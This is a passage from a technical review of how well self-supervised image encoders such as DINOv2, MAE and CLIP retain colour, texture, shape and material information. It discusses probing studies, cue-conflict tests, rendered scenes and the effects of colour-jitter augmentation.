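A test based on clusters might also favour encoders that learned by clustering. PCL-v2, which combines a contrastive loss with clustering, and MoCHi, a contrastive method, both have a linear ImageNet accuracy of 67.6% after the same amount of training, but PCL-v2 has an NMI of 68.9 on the reverse probe and MoCHi has 65.3. Laina and colleagues answer that the best ResNet-50 encoders in their test, MoCo-v3 and OBoW, do not learn by clustering in this way. They add that SeLa and DeepCluster-v2 use different clustering algorithms during training, with 3,000 clusters instead of 1,000. This makes a technical bias less likely.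 An encoder trained to form compact groups may still have a real advantage, but its high score would then reflect how neatly it groups images rather than how many concepts can be decoded from it.

The architecture also makes a large difference. DINO reaches an NMI of 68.7 with a ResNet-50 and 81.5 with a vision transformer, while the ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels scores 83.2. Transformers might therefore give different gains for materials and textures, but the breakdown by group appears to cover only ResNet-50 encoders.

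The researchers also repeated the test on Places365. They formed new clusters from the features of four encoders and trained new reverse probes, using the true scene labels in place of the ImageNet classes. DeepCluster-v2 scored highest and MoCo-v2 lowest, as on ImageNet, but SwAV and SeLa-v2 swapped ranks. With 500 clusters, the scores ranged from 54.4 to 58.1.

ObjectNet, a collection of images showing household objects in unusual positions and settings, was a harder test. The researchers applied the ImageNet clusters and probes to it without retraining. They left out the ImageNet labels, since some of ObjectNet's objects have no ImageNet class. The probe for MoCo-v2 predicted the right cluster for 40% of ImageNet images but 13% of ObjectNet images. For OBoW, accuracy fell from 47% to 12%. The other encoders ranked in roughly the same order as on ImageNet.

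Such a large fall suggests that the relation between concepts and clusters depends partly on where ImageNet objects usually appear. If "chair" predicts a cluster because chairs usually stand in dining rooms, it will predict that cluster less well for a photo of a chair lying on a bed. The expert models may also make more mistakes on these pictures, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

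### Evidence from DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE

Nobody appears to have repeated the breakdown by concept group on these encoders. Repeating it would be laborious because the study's code repository, *Quantized Reverse Probing*, lists the code, models and data as "coming soon". None of the related results on clusters adds concept groups to ImageNet labels.

*Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) compares clusters of DINOv3 features with animal species, using V-measure, which is NMI on a scale from 0 to 1. With one common procedure, DINOv3 scored 0.96 for birds and 0.95 for mammals, and DINOv2 scored 0.90 and 0.86. As with MoCo-v3, other concepts can add little to predicting clusters that match species this closely. Testing whether the features also separate images within a species would require labels for plumage, fur or background.

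MAE's clusters match object categories much less closely than DINO's. On the original ImageNet-9 images, Lowe and colleagues obtained an AMI of 44 for MAE, using averaged patch tokens, compared with 72 for DINO with the same architecture. They left out DINOv2 because its training data overlap with the test datasets they wanted to use. That overlap would not rule out using DINOv2 to repeat the reverse-probing study, whose encoders were also trained on the ImageNet images. Lowe and colleagues also noticed that clusters of house-number photographs followed the colour and font of the digits more than the digits themselves, so self-supervised encoders sometimes group images by low-level properties.

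Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023), in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, come closest to comparing concept groups on DINOv2 and MAE. They created simple scenes in which all the objects share one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, chosen independently. Their textures include metal and rubber, which other studies would call materials. They ran K-means on the frozen features and matched the clusters to the values of each attribute to maximise accuracy. Random clusters would be about 10% accurate.

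| Encoder | Shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 77.5% | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| DINO | 86.2% | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| DINOv2 | 98.1% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| MAE | 13.5% | 15.1% | 64.7% |

DINOv2's clusters correspond almost perfectly to shapes, while MAE's correspond mostly to colours. MAE's result fits its training task of filling in missing pixels. A network trained to remove noise from images, which also depends on exact pixels, forms clusters similar to MAE's on ImageNet. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) reports one cluster of athletes and dogs on grass and another of various sea creatures against blue, though it only describes examples and gives no scores.

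DINOv2's 11.6% for colour follows almost automatically from its 98.1% for shape. The attributes are independent, so ten clusters that match the ten shapes perfectly cannot contain any information about colour. Vaze and colleagues likewise point out that one clustering cannot agree with several unrelated ways of dividing the images. These scores therefore don't show that DINOv2 has lost information about colour or texture.

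Another experiment suggests that the features do contain information about texture. It trained encoders further with SimGCD, a method that uses labels for some of the images with five of the ten values. Starting from DINOv2, SimGCD identified the right texture for 76.5% of the unlabelled images, compared with 54.1% starting from MAE. For colour, it reached 87.4% from DINOv2 and 99.9% from MAE. SimGCD changes the encoder, so these results do not measure frozen features, and DINOv2 had also learned from far more images than MAE. Still, DINOv2 was the better starting point for texture, even though its original clusters matched texture no better than chance.

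## Test images that separate colour, texture and shape from the object

Most bananas in photographs are yellow and most zebras are striped, so a colour or texture probe can score well by detecting the object rather than the attribute. To separate the two, researchers remove an attribute from photographs, combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, or render scenes in which every attribute varies independently.

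The benefit of independent attributes is easy to calculate. Write p(o) for the share of images that show object o, and p(c | o) for the share of those images in which it has colour c. A probe that recognises every object and always answers with its most common colour has an accuracy of

$$A = \sum_o p(o)\,\max_c\, p(c \mid o)$$

Guessing colour from the object alone gives accuracy A, which is high when most objects have their usual colour. If every object appears equally often in ten colours, A is 10%, and a probe can score higher only by using the visible colour. Grey pictures test for this shortcut directly, because a colour probe that still beats the majority baseline on them must be using something other than colour.

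Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, measured how much the cues overlap in photographs. They cut out the main object and made three pictures from it, one for each cue. A depth map kept only the shape, and four grey patches from inside the outline kept only the texture. For colour, they split the picture into waves of different frequencies and shifted these at random, which destroys outlines but keeps the overall colours. They then used object labels to train a small network on each kind of picture. The classes came from ImageNet, in three sets: one where they expected shape to matter most, one for texture and one for colour.

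| Classes chosen for | Accuracy from shape | From texture | From colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (12 classes) | 90% | 84% | 71% |
| Texture (14 classes) | 64% | 81% | 65% |
| Colour (17 classes) | 70% | 73% | 82% |

Even for classes chosen for their shape, colour alone identifies the object 71% of the time, where chance is about 8%. This figure may be somewhat too high, because shifting the waves preserves the amount of fine and coarse detail in the picture, so the "colour" pictures keep some texture. The cues still overlap enough that a probe on ordinary photographs could often use one in place of another.

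### Colour probes on grey pictures

*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* tests whether a linear probe can predict an object's canonical colour from a picture without colour. Its dataset has 708 object classes, each labelled with one of ten colours. The labels come from an earlier collection of object–colour pairs and from Wikidata, an open database, where the researchers kept only entries with a single colour. They limited Pokémon characters to 50 classes because so many of the Wikidata entries were Pokémon. They collected up to five pictures per class and discarded those in which the object did not have its usual colour. White is the most common label, with 99 of the 708 classes, so the majority baseline is 13.98%.

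The researchers converted the pictures to greyscale and equalised their histograms, which spreads the brightness values evenly over the available range. Without this second step, a probe might rely on yellow objects tending to be brighter than blue ones. They averaged the patch tokens at every layer of the encoder and trained a separate probe on each layer. They tested the probes on object classes absent from training. Each probe gives one answer per class, based on its average probabilities over the pictures of that class. The table shows the best layer for four sizes of DINOv2.

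| Encoder | Parameters | Colour pictures | Greyscale | Equalised greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 22 million | 71.1% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| DINOv2-B | 86 million | 77.0% | 48.6% | 43.8% |
| DINOv2-L | 304 million | 79.4% | 51.0% | 46.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 80.6% | 51.8% | 48.0% |

Larger encoders do better in every column. Equalising the brightness lowers the probes' scores by only four or five points, so brightness explains little of their success on grey pictures. DINOv2-B scores 63.0 points above the majority baseline on colour pictures and 29.8 points above it on equalised grey ones. The other sizes also keep about half of their margin over the baseline.

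A colour score on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence that an encoder represents visible colour. If an encoder scored 45% on this dataset in full colour, the probe might not be using colour at all. DINOv2-B's 77% is harder to explain this way, although the greyscale score may understate how well object cues alone predict colour, since removing colour also makes the objects harder to recognise. The scores don't show that half of the margin on colour pictures comes from object cues, because a probe trained on colour pictures may ignore those cues and use visible colour, which is more reliable. This dataset can't separate the two explanations because every object in it has its usual colour. The colour attributes that Oneata and colleagues probed on ordinary photographs can't separate them either.

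The study also compares five encoders of similar size.

| Encoder | Equalised greyscale | 95% confidence interval | Loss compared with colour pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 43.8% | 37.0–50.7% | 32.8 points |
| SigLIP | 42.4% | 37.7–47.2% | 39.5 points |
| CLIP | 41.5% | 38.4–44.6% | 34.9 points |
| MAE | 40.3% | 35.3–45.4% | 35.3 points |
| Swin-V2 | 40.2% | 35.8–44.6% | 37.1 points |

The intervals overlap so much that the encoders' ranking means little. But DINOv2 and MAE, which learned without captions, do about as well as CLIP and SigLIP, so an encoder can place grey bananas near other yellow things without training on the words "yellow banana". MAE's colour accuracy peaks in the middle of the network and falls noticeably towards the end, so probing only the last layer would understate it.

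### Recoloured objects and shared mistakes

Greyscale conversion might leave traces of the original colours. To check this, the researchers used Visual-CounterFact, which pairs pictures of an object in its usual colour and in an unusual one, such as a blue strawberry. They converted both versions to equalised greyscale. On the recoloured pictures, a probe for the new colour scored close to its majority baseline, so the conversion had removed nearly all trace of that colour. A probe for the object's usual colour scored well above its own baseline on both versions, with similar results from layer to layer.

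The check supports the claim that the probes do not rely on leftover colour. It does not show what a colour probe would predict for a visibly blue strawberry, because the recoloured pictures also lost their colour before the test. Training a probe on normal colour photographs and testing it on the recoloured ones in full colour would show this. The probe would predict "blue" if it relied on the pixels and "red" if it relied on what the object is.

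The researchers also tested whether colour predictions depend on which object the features resemble. They trained a second probe to name the object, then checked whether the colour probe's answer matched the canonical colour of the named object, even if the name was wrong. For example, if the object probe mistakes a grey lemon for a lime, "green" counts as a match. In the later layers of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and Swin-V2, the colours matched for around 55–65% of the objects. The rate was lower for MAE.

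If the two probes were unrelated and each predicted the ten colours in the proportions of the dataset, they would match about 10% of the time. The match rate is also higher than the colour probes' accuracy of 40–44%, so the predicted colour fits the predicted object more often than it fits the real one. This suggests that the two probes make related mistakes. It is good evidence that colour predictions are linked to object identity, but it does not establish that the colour probe derives the colour from the object. Both probes might respond to a leafy texture, for example, with one predicting "fern" and the other "green".

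Greyscale pictures still contain texture, material and the layout of light and dark areas. The researchers regard these as part of what makes an object recognisable. That is reasonable for their question, but it complicates a comparison of concept groups because colours are also associated with materials. Foliage is mostly green, bare metal grey and untreated wood brown, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising materials without identifying any object. Objects that share a material but differ in colour, such as painted plastic toys, would help to separate the two explanations. The researchers also warn against applying their conclusions to materials or textures, which would need different controls.

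### Shape from one object and texture from another

No simple conversion removes the texture from a photograph and leaves the rest intact. Cue-conflict images instead combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, so an image might show a knife with the skin of an elephant. The standard set dates from 2019. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 1,280 images in 16 classes, made from 160 pictures that supply shapes and 48 that supply textures. An algorithm alters the shape picture until certain statistics of its features in a neural network match those of the texture picture.

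If a network calls n_s of the images by their shape and n_t by their texture, its shape bias is

$$B = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Images that the model assigns to neither the shape's class nor the texture's class do not count. People mostly classify by shape, while the convolutional networks of 2019 trained on ImageNet labels mostly classified by texture.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether these networks lose shape information or retain it without using it. They froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50, both trained with labels, and trained linear probes on their features for cue-conflict images. One probe classified shape and another classified texture, each with 16 classes, so chance accuracy was 6.25%.

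| Network | Named by shape | Named by texture | Neither | Shape decoded | Texture decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.3% | 32.1% | 48.6% | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.3% | 41.1% | 42.6% | 66.2% | 80.9% |

When AlexNet's answer matched either the shape or the texture in an image, it usually matched the texture, yet shape was easier to decode than texture from its convolutional layers. Part of the gap between 77.9% and 19.3% arises because the probes were trained on repainted images, whereas the network's output layer had been trained only on ordinary photographs. This difference in training applies to both cues, so it cannot explain why their order reversed. Hermann and colleagues also found that shape accuracy fell in the layers just before the output, so some of the shape information is lost there.

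A cue can be easy to decode and still rarely decide the answer, as a calculation with two features shows. Suppose an encoder has one feature for shape and one for texture. Both features average 1 in photographs of one class of object and −1 in photographs of another. Within each class, they vary independently and are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for shape and 0.5 for texture. The best linear classifier for photographs weights each feature in inverse proportion to its variance, so it gives texture four times the weight of shape.

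When an image has the shape of the first class and the texture of the second, this classifier's score averages 1 − 4 = −3, with a standard deviation of √(1 + 16 × 0.25), or about 2.2. It therefore chooses the class that matches the shape only 9% of the time. With the same encoder, a probe trained to classify shape would use the shape feature alone and be right 84% of the time.

In a more recent example, the canonical-colour study showed grey pictures of objects to three models that pass an image encoder's features to a language model, and asked for each object's typical colour. PaliGemma answered correctly for only 4.1% of the objects, although a linear probe on its internal image features reached 43.2%. For Molmo, the figures were 44.5% and 42.7%. The researchers suspect that the form of the answers and the models' preferred responses affect such results, so PaliGemma's low score does not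 mean that it lacks the information.

### Texture bias in self-supervised encoders

A self-supervised encoder does not output object names, so to measure its shape bias, researchers first train a linear classifier on its frozen features using labelled ImageNet photographs. The measured bias therefore depends on both the encoder and how the classifier weights the encoder's features.

*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) tested eight self-supervised ResNet-50 networks this way, all trained with contrastive learning, including two versions of MoCo and three sizes of SimCLR. Most had a strong texture bias like that of networks trained with labels. The SimCLR versions chose the texture in 58.3–61.2% of cases, about the same as the supervised Inception-V3 (60.7%). The self-supervised and supervised networks also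 tended to make mistakes on the same images, and these differed from the mistakes people made.

Hermann and colleagues measured a similar 63% for their own SimCLR network, compared with 78% for a supervised ResNet-50. When they trained the supervised network with SimCLR's image distortions, its figure fell to 60%, so the distortions probably mattered more than the absence of labels. Both sets of results come from convolutional networks that predate DINO and MAE, so they are not evidence about transformers trained on a hundred million images.

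Later transformers seem to rely more on shape. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) cites earlier findings that vision transformers classify cue-conflict images by shape more often than convolutional networks do, and that CLIP has a high shape bias. Kim and colleagues trained linear classifiers on three frozen versions of DINOv2 and found a statistically significant preference for shape in each. The p-values were 0.030, 0.011 and less than 10⁻²⁰ on the standard cue-conflict images, and all about 0.001 or lower on a new set of test images.

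This is the most direct evidence on a current self-supervised encoder, but Kim and colleagues give p-values for DINOv2 without the sizes of its preferences, so the model could follow shape in 55% of cases or in 90%. DINOv2 also differs from the networks of 2020 in architecture, training task and training data, and any of these could account for the change.

### What cue-conflict images measure

Many of the standard images are hard to recognise, which is one reason to be careful with even the older percentages. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in a sample of images and measured how well their answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. If people cannot tell which texture an image shows, a network's failure to name it may be due more to the image than to the network.

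Another problem, which *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out, is that the repainted images preserve colours and pieces of outline from the texture picture as well as its texture. An image repainted with elephant skin is also grey, so a network that classifies it as an elephant may be responding to the colour. This is a serious flaw for comparisons between concept groups, because it merges two of them, texture and colour.

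The shape-bias formula also doesn't show how often a network names the shape or texture correctly. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network that names 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that names 80% and 20%. Similarly low rates occur in practice. When convolutional networks could choose from all thousand ImageNet classes, they named the shape in only 4% of the standard images and the texture in 21%. Limiting them to a short list of classes raised these figures to 20% and 30%.

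To avoid these problems, Kim and colleagues built a set of 6,000 images that present one cue at a time. Ten classes, such as clocks and hourglasses, test shape, and ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral, test texture. A network ranks all its possible labels for each image. If the correct label has rank r_i for image i, the network's sensitivity to the cue is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

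Ranks of 1, 2 and 10 on three images give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. The preference for shape is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities. On this measure, the well-known texture bias of a standard ResNet-50 nearly disappears, with a texture preference of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the older images.

The new images are easier to recognise. Convolutional networks correctly identify 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, and human agreement on textures rises to 0.80. However, the two cues no longer conflict within an image. A preference for shape now means that a network recognises clocks from their outlines better than strawberries from their surfaces. This could also happen because the chosen clocks are easier to recognise. The older and newer tests measure different things, so agreement between them, as for DINOv2, is more informative than either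 result alone.

Neither test measures how much a network depends on texture in ordinary pictures. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes this point about cue-conflict images, which show which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. In most photographs the two agree, and a network that follows texture when they disagree might do nearly as well on photographs with the texture removed.

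Navon figures, an older design that Hermann and colleagues also used, come closer to balancing shape and texture. In each figure, many small copies of one letter form the outline of a large letter. The large letter serves as the shape and the small ones as the texture, so both cues draw on the same 26 letters. AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks trained on these figures learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. This is evidence against the idea that convolutional networks are inherently unable to learn shape. But the figures are much less realistic, because a texture made of letters has little in common with fur or brick.

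### Rendered scenes

Researchers can control every attribute of a rendered scene. CLEVR, a widely used set of rendered scenes, shows cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain floor. The objects come in eight colours, two sizes and two materials, shiny metal and dull rubber. The later CLEVRTex has more varied surfaces based on real textures.

In 2025, researchers used both sets to compare attributes in the original DINO, without training a probe. They removed the background and searched 5,000 other images for the ten whose CLS tokens were most similar to that of a query image. They checked what share of these ten matched the query, first in shape alone and then in more attributes at once.

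| Attributes that had to match | CLEVR | CLEVRTex |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 81.2% | 100.0% |
| Shape, size and material | 62.8% | 12.8% |
| Shape, size, material and colour | 13.0% | – |

The researchers concluded that self-supervised features preserve shape and size but not colour, material or texture. The results support only part of this conclusion, because each added attribute makes a match harder, and by different amounts. If DINO's similarities ignored colour completely, about one in eight of the images that match in the other attributes would also match in colour by chance. The match rate would then fall from 62.8% to about 8%, or to somewhat more than that if several objects in a scene could match. The measured rate of 13.0% is not far above this, so colour seems to have little influence on which scenes DINO treats as similar.

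DINO's similarities do, however, reflect material to some extent. On CLEVRTex, 75.1% of the retrieved images matched in shape and size, and 12.8% matched in material as well. That is about one in six of the images with the right shape and size, whereas chance would account for only a few per cent because the set has dozens of materials. SlotDiffusion, a method that learns a separate vector for each object, reached only 1.4% for all three properties together.

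Colour could be decodable from the CLS tokens and still hardly affect the ranking, because the similarity of two tokens, like K-means clustering, depends mostly on the features that vary most. Only a trained probe would show whether colour is decodable.

### Tying a colour to the right object

A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same shapes and colours as one of a blue cube and a red sphere. To distinguish them, an encoder has to represent which colour belongs to which object, a task known as attribute binding. Ordinary attribute probes do not test this, because probes for "red" and "cube" can both be perfectly accurate on an encoder that cannot tell the two pictures apart.

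Suppose an encoder adds up one vector for every colour and shape it detects. The two pictures then have identical features:

$$u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{cube}} + v_{\text{sphere}}$$

Suppose an encoder represents a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere by adding separate vectors for red, blue, cube and sphere. A picture of a blue cube and a red sphere then has the same features, so a probe can only guess whether the cube is red or blue, and will be right half the time. If the encoder instead adds a vector for "red cube" to one for "blue sphere", the two pictures have different features. Eight colours and three shapes require 24 such vectors. In a space with hundreds of features, they can all be linearly independent, and a linear probe can then detect "red cube" and ignore the rest.

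*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP's image encoder on scenes with two objects. It trained a linear probe for each kind of object. The cube probe, for example, had to predict the cube's colour regardless of the other object's colour. No pair of coloured objects appeared in both the training and test scenes. The probes reached 0.96 accuracy on CLEVR.

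Koishigarina and colleagues list 0.12 as the random baseline for eight colours, but a probe that only detects which two colours are present would score at least 0.5. They also ran a more suitable control, training encoders to detect all the attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders scored 0.66, so CLIP's 0.96 is strong evidence that its image features link attributes to objects. Accuracy in the second test fell from about 0.9 with two objects to around 0.6 with many. A probe that only detected which colours were present would do much worse, since with five differently coloured objects it would be right a fifth of the time.

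In another test, the scenes contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of them also contained a single red sphere. A linear probe detected the red sphere with an accuracy above 0.80 in scenes of up to 35 objects, while an untrained CLIP encoder stayed at chance. This result is not conclusive, because the probe could have succeeded by counting. A scene without the red sphere has as many red objects as cubes, and adding the sphere gives it one more red object than cubes. A linear probe could detect that difference if the features recorded both counts precisely. Such precision seems difficult with 35 objects, but the two-object test avoids the problem.

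CLIP does not use these links when it matches images to captions. Given the choice between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, it chose correctly 56% of the time on CLEVR, where chance is 50%. When Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied the caption vectors by a single trained matrix, leaving both encoders unchanged, accuracy rose to 95%. As with shape in AlexNet, the information could be decoded but did not determine the model's output.

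Their other scenes show that rendered images can still contain shortcuts. PUG:SPAR contains pairs of realistic animals with surfaces such as "blue", "grass", "red" and "stone". The left animal is always blue or grass and the right one is always red or stone, so an animal's position rules out two of the four answers. The researchers made a new version, PUG:SPARE, in which any surface can appear on either side. CLIP's probes scored 0.99 on the original and 0.95 on the new version, which has eight possible surfaces. High accuracy on "stone" is encouraging for materials, but these probes tested only CLIP, and an encoder trained without captions may not bind attributes as well.

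Simple scenes can also make an attribute easier to detect than it is in photographs. A probe can separate CLEVR's two materials by detecting highlights alone, because the metal is always shiny and the rubber never is. Real wood can be rough or varnished, pale or nearly black, and it often covers only part of an object. A perfect score for material on CLEVR would therefore be weak evidence that a probe could detect wood in photographs of living rooms.

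The caption experiment gives a rough idea of how much results can differ between rendered scenes and photographs. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained their matrix on captioned photographs and tested it on ARO, which uses real pictures. The matrix raised CLIP's accuracy at matching attributes to objects only from 0.63 to 0.69. Retraining all of CLIP with similarly scrambled captions, which takes much more computation, gave 0.71. Both results are far below the 0.95 on CLEVR, but the experiment does not show whether this is because the encoder binds attributes less well in real scenes or because the captions are harder to tell apart.

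## Changing the training to see which attributes are lost

DINOv2 and MAE differ in training task, image distortions and number of training images, so probing the finished encoders cannot show which of these differences makes an attribute easier or harder to decode. The gains from texture and colour labels shrink between MoCo-v1 and MoCo-v3, but several parts of the method changed, so the cause is again unclear. To isolate a cause, researchers can train the same network several times on the same images, vary one part of the training, and run the same probe on each result. If only the strength of the colour distortion varies and "red" becomes harder to decode as the distortion gets stronger, the distortion is the likely cause.

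Even a single change to the training can give misleading results if the other settings no longer suit it. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, retrained DINOv2 on ImageNet with random crops but no colour distortion. A linear probe for objects reached 49.6% with training settings tuned for larger datasets, and 78.7% with settings tuned for ImageNet. The first result alone would have suggested that DINOv2 needs colour distortion.

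### How colour jitter removes colour

Colour jitter randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each view. Suppose one feature of a view is αh + o, where h measures the view's colour and o depends only on the object's shape. Jitter adds an independent random shift with variance σ² to h in each view. Two views of the same picture share o, so the expected squared difference between their features is 2α²σ².

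The contrastive loss penalises this difference. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, analyse the loss for features of length 1 and a very large number of non-matching images. Apart from constants, it becomes

$$L = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}$$

where x and x⁺ are views of the same image and x⁻ is a view of another. Training can lower the first term by shrinking α, which removes colour from the feature. The second term is low when different images have different features. Shrinking α can raise it, because red and green objects of the same shape then move closer together.

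Colour can survive training even when jitter makes it unreliable. Suppose a red apple and a green apple have the same shape, and jitter swaps the two colours in 10% of views. The encoder's task is to match a view of the red apple with its partner, given one other view of each apple. An encoder that ignores colour is right half the time and has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. An encoder that matches by colour, and guesses when both candidates look the same, is right 82% of the time, and its loss can fall to 0.41. If jitter swaps the colours in half of all views, colour no longer helps. If the apples also differ in shape, shape alone identifies the right partner, and encoding colour as well just makes matching views less alike.

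The colour jitter used in practice can be mild. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes a training procedure that shifts hue by at most 0.03 of the colour circle, about 11 degrees, so a red apple would usually stay red or turn slightly orange. Hue jitter also shifts every colour in a view by the same angle, which preserves the contrast between a red cushion and a green chair. Some colour information may also survive because probes read the layer before the projection head.

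von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, give a more general account. They divide the factors behind an image into content, which augmentation leaves unchanged, and style, which it may change. If the factors determine the image through a smooth, invertible function, and some further conditions hold, matching views while spreading the features out recovers the content up to an invertible transformation. In their tests on rendered objects, colour distortion led the encoder to discard hue and keep position. Crops had the opposite effect, provided they were large enough.

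Their theory allows style to depend on content (most bananas, for example, are yellow). Colour jitter could therefore remove a green banana's visible colour from the features while a probe for canonical colour still predicts "yellow".

### When colour crowds out shape and texture

Robinson and colleagues tested the competition between attributes on images whose colour, shape and texture were each chosen independently from ten options. They trained 33 versions of SimCLR with a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and varied how hard it was to tell matching from non-matching views. Lowering τ makes this harder by giving more weight to the non-matching images that look most similar. Choosing similar images as the non-matching ones also makes it harder.

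Linear probes predicted colour well and shape and texture badly when the training task was easy, but the order reversed when it was hard. Colour was already easy to decode from an untrained network, so an encoder can solve the easy task using colour without learning much else. Across the 33 encoders, a lower training loss went with fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture.

A proof by Robinson and colleagues helps to explain the reversal. If all the images in a comparison share some attribute, an encoder that minimises the loss must discard that attribute. In a batch of red objects, for example, "red" does not help to identify a partner. Concentrating on images that the encoder represents similarly has much the same effect, because those images share the attributes it already uses. But they also prove, for idealised data, that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss with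 or without any given attribute, so the loss alone does not determine which attributes the encoder keeps.

### Varying the strength of the jitter

In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of colour loss. They trained a ResNet-18 on small photographs from STL10 using SimSiam, which matches views of the same image without contrasting them with other images. They varied only the strength of the colour jitter. As the jitter became stronger, the features contained less information about each image's colour histogram, and linear probes became less accurate at classifying flower species and dishes of food, where colour helps.

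SimSiam trains a small network to predict the features of one altered view of an image from those of another. Lee and colleagues show that if this predictor is optimal, the expected loss equals the variance of an image's features across its altered views. Unlike the contrastive loss, this loss has no separate term that rewards the model for telling images apart.

Their remedy, AugSelf, adds a task that requires the information jitter would otherwise remove. A second small network receives the features of both views and predicts how the views differ in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. It can do so only if the features retain some colour information. A similar task is to predict how the views differ in cropping. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes after each kind of training.

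| Added task | Objects (STL10) | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 59.2% | 34.0% |
| Predict cropping | 86.0% | 62.1% | 35.7% |
| Predict colour changes | 85.6% | 71.1% | 40.3% |
| Both | 85.7% | 72.2% | 41.6% |

Most of the gain on flowers and food comes from predicting the colour changes, while object accuracy stays almost the same. This is good evidence that ordinary SimSiam training had lost useful colour information, and that the network could have kept it without getting worse at recognising objects.

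Flower accuracy is only an indirect measure of colour, since shape and texture also distinguish species. Lee and colleagues therefore rearranged the red, green and blue channels of images into all six possible orders and trained a linear probe to identify the order. Its accuracy was 24.7% on the ordinary SimSiam features and 60.5% with AugSelf, compared with 16.7% by chance. So ordinary training left only a little of this information in a form that a linear probe could recover.

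The benefit was smaller for a larger network. With a ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, AugSelf raised flower accuracy from 88.1% to 90.7%, a gain of 2.6 points compared with 13.0 for the small network. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, because the larger network made far fewer mistakes to begin with. AugSelf removed about 22% of the larger network's errors, compared with 32% for the small one.

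### Realistic changes of light

In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) changed the kind of colour distortion instead of its strength. Default jitter can turn a red flower blue, which a change in lighting never does. Planckian jitter imitates light sources with temperatures between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, roughly from warm lamplight to blue sky. It multiplies the red, green and blue channels by the colour of the simulated light, then alters brightness and contrast. Matching such views should teach an encoder to ignore the lighting but not the colour of the surface.

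They trained a ResNet-18 with SimSiam on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 object classes, and ran linear probes on CIFAR-100 and on Flowers-102, which covers 102 flower species.

| Colour changes during training | CIFAR-100 | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Brightness and contrast only | 31.8% | 42.0% |
| Default jitter and random greyscale | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| Default jitter without greyscale | 42.0% | 37.0% |
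| Planckian jitter | 47.3% | 42.8% |
| Default and Planckian features joined | 63.5% | 51.7% |

Compared with the default jitter, Planckian jitter raises flower accuracy by 12.8 points but lowers CIFAR-100 accuracy by 12.6. Colour matters less for CIFAR-100's objects, and the default jitter makes the network rely more on shape and texture. Joining the two sets of features gives the best result on both datasets, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. The joined vector is also twice as long, which could explain some of the gain, but in a similar test on ImageNet, joining two encoders that were both trained with default jitter usually helped much less.

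The table also shows that random greyscale, which turns some views grey, lowered flower accuracy more than jitter did. Without greyscale, default jitter gives almost the same results on both datasets as no colour changes.

The flower result reversed when Zini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on full-size ImageNet pictures. Default jitter reached 93.2% on Flowers-102 and Planckian jitter 90.3%. Planckian jitter was still better on bird species, by 1.8 points, but was worse by the same amount on fruit and vegetables.

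Further tests suggest why. Turning the flower pictures grey at test time reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 89.5% with default jitter, but from 89.0% to 21.4% with Planckian jitter. Shrinking the pictures to 64 pixels across and enlarging them again left accuracy at 70.1% with Planckian jitter and 49.2% with default jitter. The default encoder's probe therefore relied on fine detail and hardly needed colour, while the Planckian encoder's probe relied heavily on colour. At full resolution, the pictures show enough detail for the default encoder's probe to score slightly higher. A high score on Flowers-102 is thus weak evidence that the features contain colour.

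### Do contrastive encoders depend more on colour?

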